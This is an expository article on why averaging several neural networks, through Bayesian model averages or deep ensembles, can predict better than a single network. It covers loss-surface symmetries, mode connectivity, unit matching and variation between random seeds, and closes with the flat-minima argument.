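# Why averaging several neural network solutions can predict better than choosing one

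## What does it mean to average over several solutions?

Model averaging means making a prediction by taking the mean of several trained models' answers. When the models are neural networks, they often share one design but have different internal settings after training. One reason to average them comes from Bayesian statistics. If the data leave it uncertain which settings are right, a prediction should reflect all the plausible ones. The other reason is practical, since engineers noticed long ago that several networks averaged together tend to make fewer mistakes than the individual networks do.

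### Networks, training and test data

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of the labels cat, dog and fox. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The units between the input and output are called hidden units, and the layout of layers and units is called the network's architecture. Training adjusts the weights, which are written together as one long list, w.

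Training needs a set of examples with known answers, D, and a training loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs fit those answers badly. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard procedure, gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. In the usual form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses only a small random batch of the examples. The weights start at random values (random initialisation). Because the starting weights and the order of the examples are both random, two runs on the same data end at different weights.

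The loss surface is like a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight and the training loss as its height. Training moves downhill on this surface, and a solution is a low place where a run ends. A minimum's basin is the region from which training descends to that minimum.

The goal of training is generalisation, which means predicting well on inputs that were not used in training. Researchers estimate it by holding back some examples as test data. A network can have a low training loss and still generalise poorly, because a flexible network can fit the noise in its examples as well as the pattern. One common remedy is weight decay, which adds a penalty λ|w|² to the loss, where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss with this penalty added is called the regularised loss.

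Even with a penalty, the training examples rarely narrow the weights down to one setting. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes modern networks as "underspecified" by their data, meaning that many settings of the weights fit the data well but can give different predictions for new inputs. If someone trains only one network, chance determines which of those predictions they get.

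### A minimum of the loss is a peak of the posterior

Here the fit term is the usual one for classifiers, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answers. (For networks that predict quantities, squared error is equivalent if the noise is Gaussian.) A Bayesian starts with a prior p(w), a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before the data come in. Bayes' theorem turns it into the posterior p(w|D), the distribution over weights given the data D. The first line below takes the negative logarithm of both sides of Bayes' theorem. The second uses a prior in which each weight is independently Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s.

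−log p(w|D) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w) + log p(D)

−log p(w|D) = −Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) + |w|²/(2s²) + constant

The second line is the regularised loss with λ = 1/(2s²), plus a constant that does not depend on w. The loss is therefore the negative log posterior up to a constant, so lowering the loss raises the posterior, and each local minimum of the loss is a local peak, or mode, of the posterior. The highest peak is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Ordinary regularised training aims to find it, but moving downhill on the loss leads to a local minimum at best.

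Buntine and Weigend (1991) already interpreted the penalty as a prior in this way in *Bayesian Back-Propagation*. A heavy penalty corresponds to a small s, meaning a firm belief that the weights are near zero. With no penalty, the prior is flat, and training looks for the weights that make the data most probable.

The height of the posterior is a probability density, so a tall, narrow peak can hold less total probability than a low, broad one. The highest point may therefore be atypical of the settings that the data support.

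### The Bayesian model average and its shortcuts

Given a posterior, the rules of probability fix how to predict the answer y for a new input x:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

Here p(y|x,w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to y. The integral adds up these probabilities over every possible setting of the weights, counting each setting in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the Bayesian model average (BMA). The equation is uncontroversial, as Wilson and Izmailov remark, but choosing a prior and computing the integral are difficult.

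Ordinary training crudely approximates the whole posterior with a spike at one setting of the weights, ŵ, so the integral becomes p(y|x,ŵ), the output of a single network. This approximation loses little if the posterior is sharply peaked and the networks under the peak make similar predictions. Wilson and Izmailov argue that modern networks rarely meet that condition.

A deep ensemble puts M spikes of equal weight where ordinary training puts one:

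p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y|x,wₘ), with m running from 1 to M

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, set this formula beside the integral, with each wₘ at a different mode.

A toy case shows how the three differ. Suppose only two settings of the weights fit the data, with posterior probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and that for a certain photograph the first network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.5. The MAP solution gives 0.9. The BMA gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. An ensemble with one member at each setting gives 0.7. Like the BMA, it averages both networks, but it weights them equally even though the first is three times as probable. A large ensemble would give 0.8 if three in four training runs ended at the first setting, but gradient descent does not ensure this.

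*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the method now called a deep ensemble, which averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, five by default. The networks share one architecture, and each is trained on the full training set from its own random start and in its own random order. Bagging, an older method, instead trains each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and that random starts and shuffling supplied enough variety on their own. They also described an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs, which the term "deep ensemble" no longer includes. An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train as a single network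 and, without further tricks, M times as much to run.

The other way to approximate the integral is to draw weights at random from the posterior and average their predictions equally. This average approaches the integral as more samples are drawn, because more probable regions are sampled more often. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* (Neal, 1993) did this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), then called hybrid Monte Carlo. The method simulates a particle moving over the loss surface with random changes of momentum, and accepts or rejects each move by a rule that makes the share of time spent in each region match its posterior probability. The task was to predict the position of a two-jointed robot arm from its two angles, using a network with 16 hidden units and 200 noisy training cases.

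One run took 500,000 gradient evaluations and about four hours on a computer of the time. Neal discarded the first half of the run and averaged the outputs of the remaining 250 networks. The squared error on 200 test cases was 0.00559, slightly better than any result from conventional training. The margin could not have been large, since noise alone contributes about 0.005 to the error. The conventional runs also benefited from the Bayesian runs, which provided their best weight-decay settings.

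### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

So far, each network has made its own prediction, and we have then averaged the predictions. Averaging the networks' weights to get a single network is a different operation, and a very small example shows the difference.

A simple example is a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its input weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum of the two hidden units' outputs. In network A, the input weights are 1 and −1. For x = 2 the hidden units give 2 and 0, and for x = −2 they give 0 and 2. The output is 2 both times, because the network computes the absolute value of x. Network B has the same hidden units in the opposite order, so its input weights are −1 and 1. It also computes the absolute value of x.

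Both networks give the same output for every input, so averaging their predictions again gives the absolute value. Averaging their weights instead makes both input weights zero, and the new network outputs 0 for every input. The weight average fails only because the two networks have their hidden units in different orders.

Real networks have the same problem. McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own small set of examples. When the two networks started from different random weights, averaging their trained weights produced a network with a very high loss. When they started from the same random weights, the averaged network had a markedly lower loss on the full training set than either of the original two.

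Starting networks from the same weights keeps their corresponding units in the same positions. This is also why practitioners can merge language models, as Song and Zheng (2026) describe in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Models fine-tuned (trained further for particular tasks) from one pretrained network tend to stay in the same basin, and averaging their weights gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of them. A deep ensemble deliberately starts its members from different weights, so it has to run every member.

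*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the numbering of hidden units matters. The researchers trained image classifiers from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, then moved the weights of one network a tenth of the way towards those of another. In their widest main setting, this step raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average when they first reordered the second network's hidden units to match the first's, and lowered it by 0.07 points when they did not. Both effects were small and varied a good deal from pair to pair.

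Kiss and colleagues also combined the two operations, mixing weights first and then outputs, and got higher accuracy than from mixing outputs alone. The outputs were logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Some ensembles average logits instead of probabilities, which generally gives a slightly different result.

### How to score a prediction

The ensemble's full answer in the toy case is cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and fox 0.1. We assume the photograph does show a cat.

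Accuracy depends only on the top label, which is right, so this prediction counts as one success, as it would if the probability of cat were 0.4 or 0.99. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, here −ln 0.7 = 0.36. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, written as 1 for cat and 0 for the others, here (0.7 − 1)² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. Lower is better for both. Some papers, including the one by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, divide the Brier score by the number of classes, giving 0.047 here, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

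If the animal had been a dog, the prediction would have counted as an error, with an NLL of 1.61 and a Brier score of 1.14. The NLL can penalize a confident mistake much more heavily than the Brier score, because it grows without limit as the probability given to the true answer approaches zero, while the Brier score never exceeds 2. A few overconfident errors can therefore dominate the average NLL on a test set. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probabilities.

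Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it can't be judged from a single prediction. If a calibrated model gives a label a probability of 0.8, then 80% of such cases should have that label, as in the example from *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023). The most common measure is the expected calibration error, described in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021). It sorts predictions into bins by their top probability, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. If a model is right on 60 of 100 predictions made with 0.7 confidence, that bin has a gap of 0.1.

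A well-calibrated model can still be useless. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that a constant prediction equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated. If half of all photographs show cats, a model that always answers 0.5 is calibrated but doesn't help identify which photographs show cats. Calibration is also easy to improve. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of their time were poorly calibrated, but that temperature scaling, which adjusts one number after training, corrected much of the problem on most datasets. Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that some newer families of networks were accurate and well calibrated without such correction. Better calibration than an uncorrected single network is therefore fairly weak evidence that an ensemble is a good model.

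### Early history

Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, tuned single networks by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, and showed that ensembles of similar networks could reduce the remaining error. The Bayesian line began separately. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. For classifiers, MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, argued that the output should be averaged over the posterior, and offered a simple approximation that moderates the outputs of the most probable network. MacKay approximated the posterior by a Gaussian, an assumption that Neal's sampling dropped. Neal (1996), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, brought the sampling work together and argued that Bayesian methods make it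 possible to use large networks on small data sets without fear of overfitting. These methods took too much computation to be used on the much larger networks that followed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then presented deep ensembles as a simpler, non-Bayesian alternative, with uncertainty estimates at least as good as those of the approximate Bayesian methods of the day. Wilson and Izmailov reject the label "non-Bayesian" for deep ensembles.

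## Why does the loss surface have many minima, and are they separate?

Two training runs that start from different random weights end far apart on the loss surface. Part of that distance arises because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing what it computes. Another part may reflect real differences in what the two networks compute, and only those differences can make averaging helpful.

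### Symmetry copies every minimum

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged, as with networks A and B. A layer of h units has h! orderings, so each solution has that many copies with the same loss.

Some units have a second symmetry. The tanh function, an S-shaped curve common in older networks, satisfies tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). Reversing the sign of every weight into a tanh unit therefore reverses the sign of its output, and reversing the sign of every weight out of it cancels the change. This can be done to each unit independently, which gives 2^h choices of sign. Together with the h! orderings of the units, this gives 2^h × h! settings of the layer's weights that compute the same function. For h = 10, that is 1,024 × 3,628,800, or about 3.7 billion.

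In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) counted about 10^55109 orderings for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Networks like this use ReLU units, as do networks A and B. A ReLU unit has no sign symmetry, but multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Weight decay breaks this symmetry because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which rescaling changes.

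Reordering units and flipping signs do not change that sum, so a Gaussian prior gives every copy the same density, and so does the posterior. The number of copies therefore does not affect the Bayesian model average. Suppose one function has a posterior probability of 0.75, spread over K copies. Each copy holds 0.75/K and makes the same prediction, so together they contribute 0.75 times that prediction. A sampler can visit only one copy of each function without missing any predictions. A deep ensemble whose members were all copies of one network would predict exactly what that network predicts. The modes that matter for averaging are the functionally distinct ones, whose networks make different predictions.

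### High loss on the straight line, low loss around it

A simple way to test whether two solutions are separate is to move in a straight line from one to the other, through the weights (1−λ)w_A + λw_B as λ goes from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its ends:

B = max over λ of L((1−λ)w_A + λw_B) − ½[L(w_A) + L(w_B)]

For networks A and B, the network at λ outputs |1−2λ||x|, which is zero at the midpoint, λ = 1/2. If the training inputs are 2 and −2, the squared error is 4 at the midpoint and 0 at both ends, so the barrier is 4.

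Barriers between real networks are just as stark. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. In the middle of the line between two VGG-16 networks, an older design of plain stacked layers, the test error rose to 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The error peaked at 80% between two ResNets, whose layers have shortcuts around them, and at 66% between two very wide ResNets.

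Garipov and colleagues then looked for a way around. Their simplest path consists of two straight segments that meet at a bend, θ. The two trained networks stay fixed as endpoints, and the bend starts in the middle of the line between them. Each step of the procedure picks a random point t on the path, computes the loss of the network there, and moves θ a little in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this minimises the average loss along the path:

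ℓ(θ) = ∫ L(φ_θ(t)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

where φ_θ(t) is the point at position t. On CIFAR-100, a version of the data with 100 classes, the procedure found paths between ResNets along which training loss and test error stayed nearly constant. The paths are not unique. Two searches between the same pair of VGG networks put the bend in places 29.6 units apart, when the endpoints themselves were 50 apart.

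Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found such paths independently with the nudged elastic band, a method from chemistry. It places a chain of networks along the straight line between two trained networks, moves each one downhill at right angles to the chain, keeps them evenly spaced, and adds new ones where the loss still rises between neighbours. Between ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the training loss rose from 0.016 at the minima to 0.032 at the highest point of the path, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network. Test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The highest loss along the path was lower for wider networks and especially for deeper ones.

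Draxler and colleagues suggested that spare capacity opens these paths, and networks A and B can illustrate the argument. With only two hidden units, no path between them keeps the loss at zero, because a unit's input weight must pass through zero to change sign. Suppose we add a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero, so that it has no effect on the output. We can give it the same input weight as the second unit and gradually shift the second unit's outgoing weight to it. The second unit then has no effect, so we can change its input weight to match the first unit's and gradually shift the first unit's outgoing weight to it. In the same way, we can then change the first unit's input weight to match the third's and shift the third's outgoing weight to it. The result is network B, and the output equals the absolute value of x throughout.

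A path that is nearly flat in average loss can still cross a region of much lower posterior density. The losses above are averages per training example, whereas the log posterior depends on the loss summed over all examples. The smallest rise that Draxler and colleagues reported for any architecture was 0.0021. Over 50,000 training images this comes to 105, so, ignoring the prior, the posterior density at the highest point of the path is lower than at the ends by a factor of e^105, or more than 10^45. A better search might find a path with a smaller rise, and a region of low density can still hold much probability if it is large enough. Still, two solutions that are connected for practical purposes can be separate peaks of the posterior, which matters for methods that sample from it.

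Later work went beyond single paths. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) constructed multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many independently trained networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extended the evidence to generative models and to contrastive models, which learn to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. Why these connections exist remains unsettled. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) argues that the common theories do not account for them.

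### Would the barriers vanish if the units lined up?

In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that barriers generally arise from the order of the units, as the one between A and B does. They proposed that, for wide enough networks, the units of most solutions that SGD reaches can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of these solutions. If so, the many minima are essentially one basin and copies of it with the units reordered.

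They first measured barriers without reordering, defining the loss as the share of training images that a network gets wrong. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units had a barrier of 0.02 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.49 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18 the barriers were 0.89 and 0.90, close to the maximum possible. In shallow networks, the barrier grew with width up to a point and then shrank. Adding layers raised it sharply.

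There are too many orderings to try them all, so Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing, a partly random search. It removed the barrier for simple networks on MNIST but failed on VGG and ResNet. As an indirect test, they shuffled the units of a single trained network to make copies, for which the conjecture is true by construction, and compared the barriers among these copies with those among independently trained networks. The two sets of barriers looked similar across more than 3,000 networks. This supports the conjecture less than it appears to, because for VGG and ResNet the search failed even among the copies, where a perfect matching certainly existed. Its failure among independent networks is therefore not evidence for or against the conjecture.

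Their theorem is also limited to untrained networks with one hidden layer. It bounds the mismatch after reordering by a quantity that shrinks as h^(−1/(2d+4)), up to logarithmic factors, where h is the number of hidden units and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many hidden units.

### How Git Re-Basin matches units

A better search came a year later. Ainsworth and colleagues described three ways to match the units of one network to those of another.

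- Activation matching runs both networks on the training data and pairs units whose outputs are most alike. For each layer this is an assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs, and fast exact algorithms exist.
- Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the ordering that brings the two lists of weights as close together as possible. Reordering one layer changes the inputs of the next, so the layers cannot be solved separately, and the full problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. The procedure therefore solves one layer at a time with the others held fixed, and goes round the layers until nothing changes. It usually takes seconds to minutes.
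- The third method learns the ordering by gradient descent on the loss of the halfway network. It gave the best results, at a much higher cost.

Weight matching compares two ways of pairing the units of networks A and B. With the units in their given order, the products of the input weights sum to 1×(−1) + (−1)×1 = −2. With B's units swapped, the sum is 2. The procedure picks the swap, which makes B identical to A and removes the barrier between them.

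On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between simple networks. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues found a clear barrier between ResNet-20 networks of standard width even after matching, but none between networks 32 times as wide, which have roughly a thousand times as many weights. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

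They also found that barriers persisted after matching early in training, and they constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect. The conjecture can therefore hold only for the kind of solution that SGD reaches. They acknowledged that a failed search cannot refute it, because one of the vast number of untried orderings may work.

### What later work changed

*REPAIR* (Jordan and colleagues, 2022) showed that part of the remaining barrier comes from "variance collapse" in the averaged network, rather than from bad matching. If two matched units vary equally but their outputs have a correlation of only 0.5, the average of the two outputs has three quarters of the variance of each. This reduction accumulates over many layers. Rescaling the signals in the averaged network reduces the problem. Git Re-Basin had worked only with one kind of normalisation, a step inside the network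 that keeps signals at a standard scale. Kiss and colleagues credit *REPAIR* with extending the results to networks with another kind and with none.

Other findings gave less support to the single-basin picture. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reported a notable barrier between convolutional networks, the usual type for images, even after matching. With large learning rates (large steps in training), SGD seemed to reach genuinely different solutions. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) pointed out that experiments had matched networks in pairs, whereas a single basin requires one ordering of each network that works for all the others at once. If B and C are each matched to A, there can still be a barrier between B and C. The same study found that barriers among three networks fell as width increased,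 so very wide networks may share a single basin.

Width may matter more than matching. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged the weights of very wide networks without reordering their units. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the standard width, the network halfway between two originals was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than they were. With weight matching the drop was 5.1 points, though both figures varied a good deal between pairs. The loss barrier was also small after temperature scaling.

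Two networks can have a low barrier between them without being relabelled copies of each other. Experiments have found that the output of layer ℓ in the halfway network is close to (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two original networks' outputs in that layer. Multiplying averaged weights by mixed signals normally produces cross terms, in which one network's weights act on the other network's signals. In very wide networks trained with enough weight decay, these cross terms are small, so the halfway network approximately combines the two networks' separate computations and gives nearly the same labels as an ensemble of the two. So far the evidence comes from small image datasets.

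### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have symmetries besides reordering. Their attention layers compare positions in a text by taking the product q·k of a query vector q and a key vector k. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix M, and every key by the transposed inverse of M, leaves q·k unchanged. Because M can vary continuously, the copies form continuous families instead of isolated points. If M is a rotation, the sum of squared weights can also stay the same, so weight decay does not single out one copy.

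*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), by Theus and colleagues, included these symmetries in the matching, and Kiss and colleagues describe it as the first demonstration of straight low-loss lines between transformers. Later results conflict. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) connected fully re-initialised models only on small datasets. It found no connection on ImageNet or three large text collections, despite extensive searches over orderings of the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports success with publicly available, independently trained image and language models, using a procedure that learns continuous transformations of both networks. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* may have searched too small a set of symmetries,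 though differences between the models could also explain the conflict. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports that vision models seem easier to align than language models.

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) treats the conjecture as largely confirmed and suggests that the loss surface may be "essentially a single connected basin" apart from symmetry. That reading is fair for wide image classifiers compared in pairs, but too strong for networks of ordinary width and still premature for transformers.

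### Connected in loss, different in prediction

It still makes sense to speak of several modes when low-loss paths join the minima, because predictions can change along a path even if the loss stays constant. Two networks can each get 25% of the test images wrong but differ in which ones. Draxler and colleagues found that the sets of misclassified test images overlapped by at most 70% for the ResNets and DenseNets (a related design) that they connected.

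Garipov and colleagues took a curve connecting two independently trained networks, paired the network at one end with networks further along, and measured the error of each two-member ensemble. The error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along. From four tenths onwards, the pair did as well as an ensemble of the two endpoints. Averaging would have gained nothing if all the networks on the curve had computed the same function with different weights.

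*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) accordingly uses "mode" to mean a distinct function. Solutions that fit the training data but disagree on other inputs count as separate modes, even if a low-loss path connects their weights. How much separately trained networks disagree has to be measured.

Straight-line connection is a stricter condition, and networks that meet it often make similar predictions. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, compared two kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10. For the first, they trained two copies of a network from the same random start on different halves of the training data, under conditions that left little or no barrier between them. They then drew the ensemble's members from the line joining the two copies. For the second, they trained networks from different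 random starts. The table gives the accuracy of the averaged predictions and how often two members gave the same wrong answer.

| Network | Accuracy, connected | Accuracy, different starts | Same wrong answer, connected | Same wrong answer, different starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | 72.2% | 78.2% | 19.7% | 10.5% |
| VGG-11 | 72.9% | 78.0% | 19.6% | 11.2% |
| One hidden layer | 52.4% | 53.8% | 24.5% | 18.5% |

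In the two deeper designs, the connected members repeated each other's mistakes nearly twice as often as separately trained members did, and their ensembles were five to six points less accurate. Some of the gap reflects extra training, because each connected ensemble came from only two training runs, while the others had a separate run for every member. Weak members in the middle of the line probably explain little of the gap, since interpolated networks in comparable settings lost only about one point of accuracy.

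Benton and colleagues, however, reported that ensembles of connected networks from their low-loss regions beat independently trained deep ensembles in accuracy and calibration. Hepburn and colleagues took their ensemble members from a straight segment between two networks that had started out identical and trained under conditions meant to keep them close. Benton and colleagues searched for large regions of low loss, which leave more room for the predictions to differ. The absence of a barrier is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks are worth averaging, and their predictions have to be compared directly.

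## Why do minima with the same training loss generalise differently?

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs on the training inputs, so networks that agree on those inputs have the same loss even if they differ elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

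D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic forecast. In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. This growth rate can be estimated from early case counts, but β and D can't be estimated separately. For example, infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fit started, and fitting the same early data more closely would not have helped.

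With neural networks, the arbitrary starting point comes from the random seed, a number that sets a run's initial weights and the order of its training examples.

### Variation between random seeds

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. To test whether the high-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that the standard deviation would be about 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of test images.

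The networks were about equally good, but they made different mistakes. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get test image i wrong. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the test error over n images is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Images that every run gets right or every run gets wrong add nothing to the sum. Nearly all the variation in the scores therefore comes from images on which the runs disagree, and these disagreements mostly cancel out over the whole test set.

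D'Amour and colleagues measured this disagreement by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of the test images, although their accuracies were almost identical. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. They tested both sets of networks on strongly corrupted ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

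| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of different ResNet-50 networks varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. Jordan found the same pattern in 1,000 ResNet-18 networks, whose true accuracy varied by 0.03 points on ImageNet and 0.26 points on a set of sketches of the same classes.

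Distribution shift does not always have this effect. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world shifts, the average standard deviation was 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on ordinary data, excluding two datasets whose shifted scores came from small subgroups. Many of its training sets combine data from several sources, which may constrain the model more than a single source would. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found little variation between seeds, with or without a shift.

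The differences are most striking in language tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary examples. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) studied smaller grammatical tasks and found that behaviour on unfamiliar sentences varied across random seeds, even though training loss and ordinary test scores were consistent.

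*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) connected such differences to the loss surface. The fine-tuned BERT models in the study fell into groups, with low loss barriers along straight lines in weight space between models in the same group and high barriers between groups. Models in one group mostly ignored word order, while those in another relied on sentence structure. The groups also differed somewhat in their ordinary validation scores, so the minima were not quite equal in quality.

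For larger language models, average scores usually vary little between training runs. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions, the models averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, they averaged 11.9% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tasks.

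As with images, language models with similar average accuracy can give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with up to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may be guessing, because models of this size did no better than chance on several of the tasks.

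The random seed matters more when a model can barely learn a skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion weights, randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer of each, and trained them further on text that included 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies never learned to answer in the required format and scored near 0%, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The copies' negative log-likelihoods also fell into two clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause the split. A model three times the size learned the format every time.

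### The argument for flat minima

These results show that minima with similar loss differ, but not which ones to prefer. A long-standing proposal is to favour flat minima, where the loss stays low if the weights change slightly, over sharp ones, where it rises quickly. One argument for this is based on description length. At a flat minimum, rounding the weights to fewer digits barely raises the loss, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. A shorter description leaves less room to memorise noise in the training data.

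The Bayesian version of the argument concerns how much posterior probability surrounds a mode. Let E(w) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w), which is the regularised loss summed over the training examples, up to a constant. The Laplace approximation replaces E near a mode ŵ with a quadratic bowl:

E(w) ≈ E(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The probability under a Gaussian peak has a known formula, so for d weights the integral over the neighbourhood of the mode is

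∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw ≈ p(D|ŵ) × p(ŵ)(2π)^(d/2) / √(det H)

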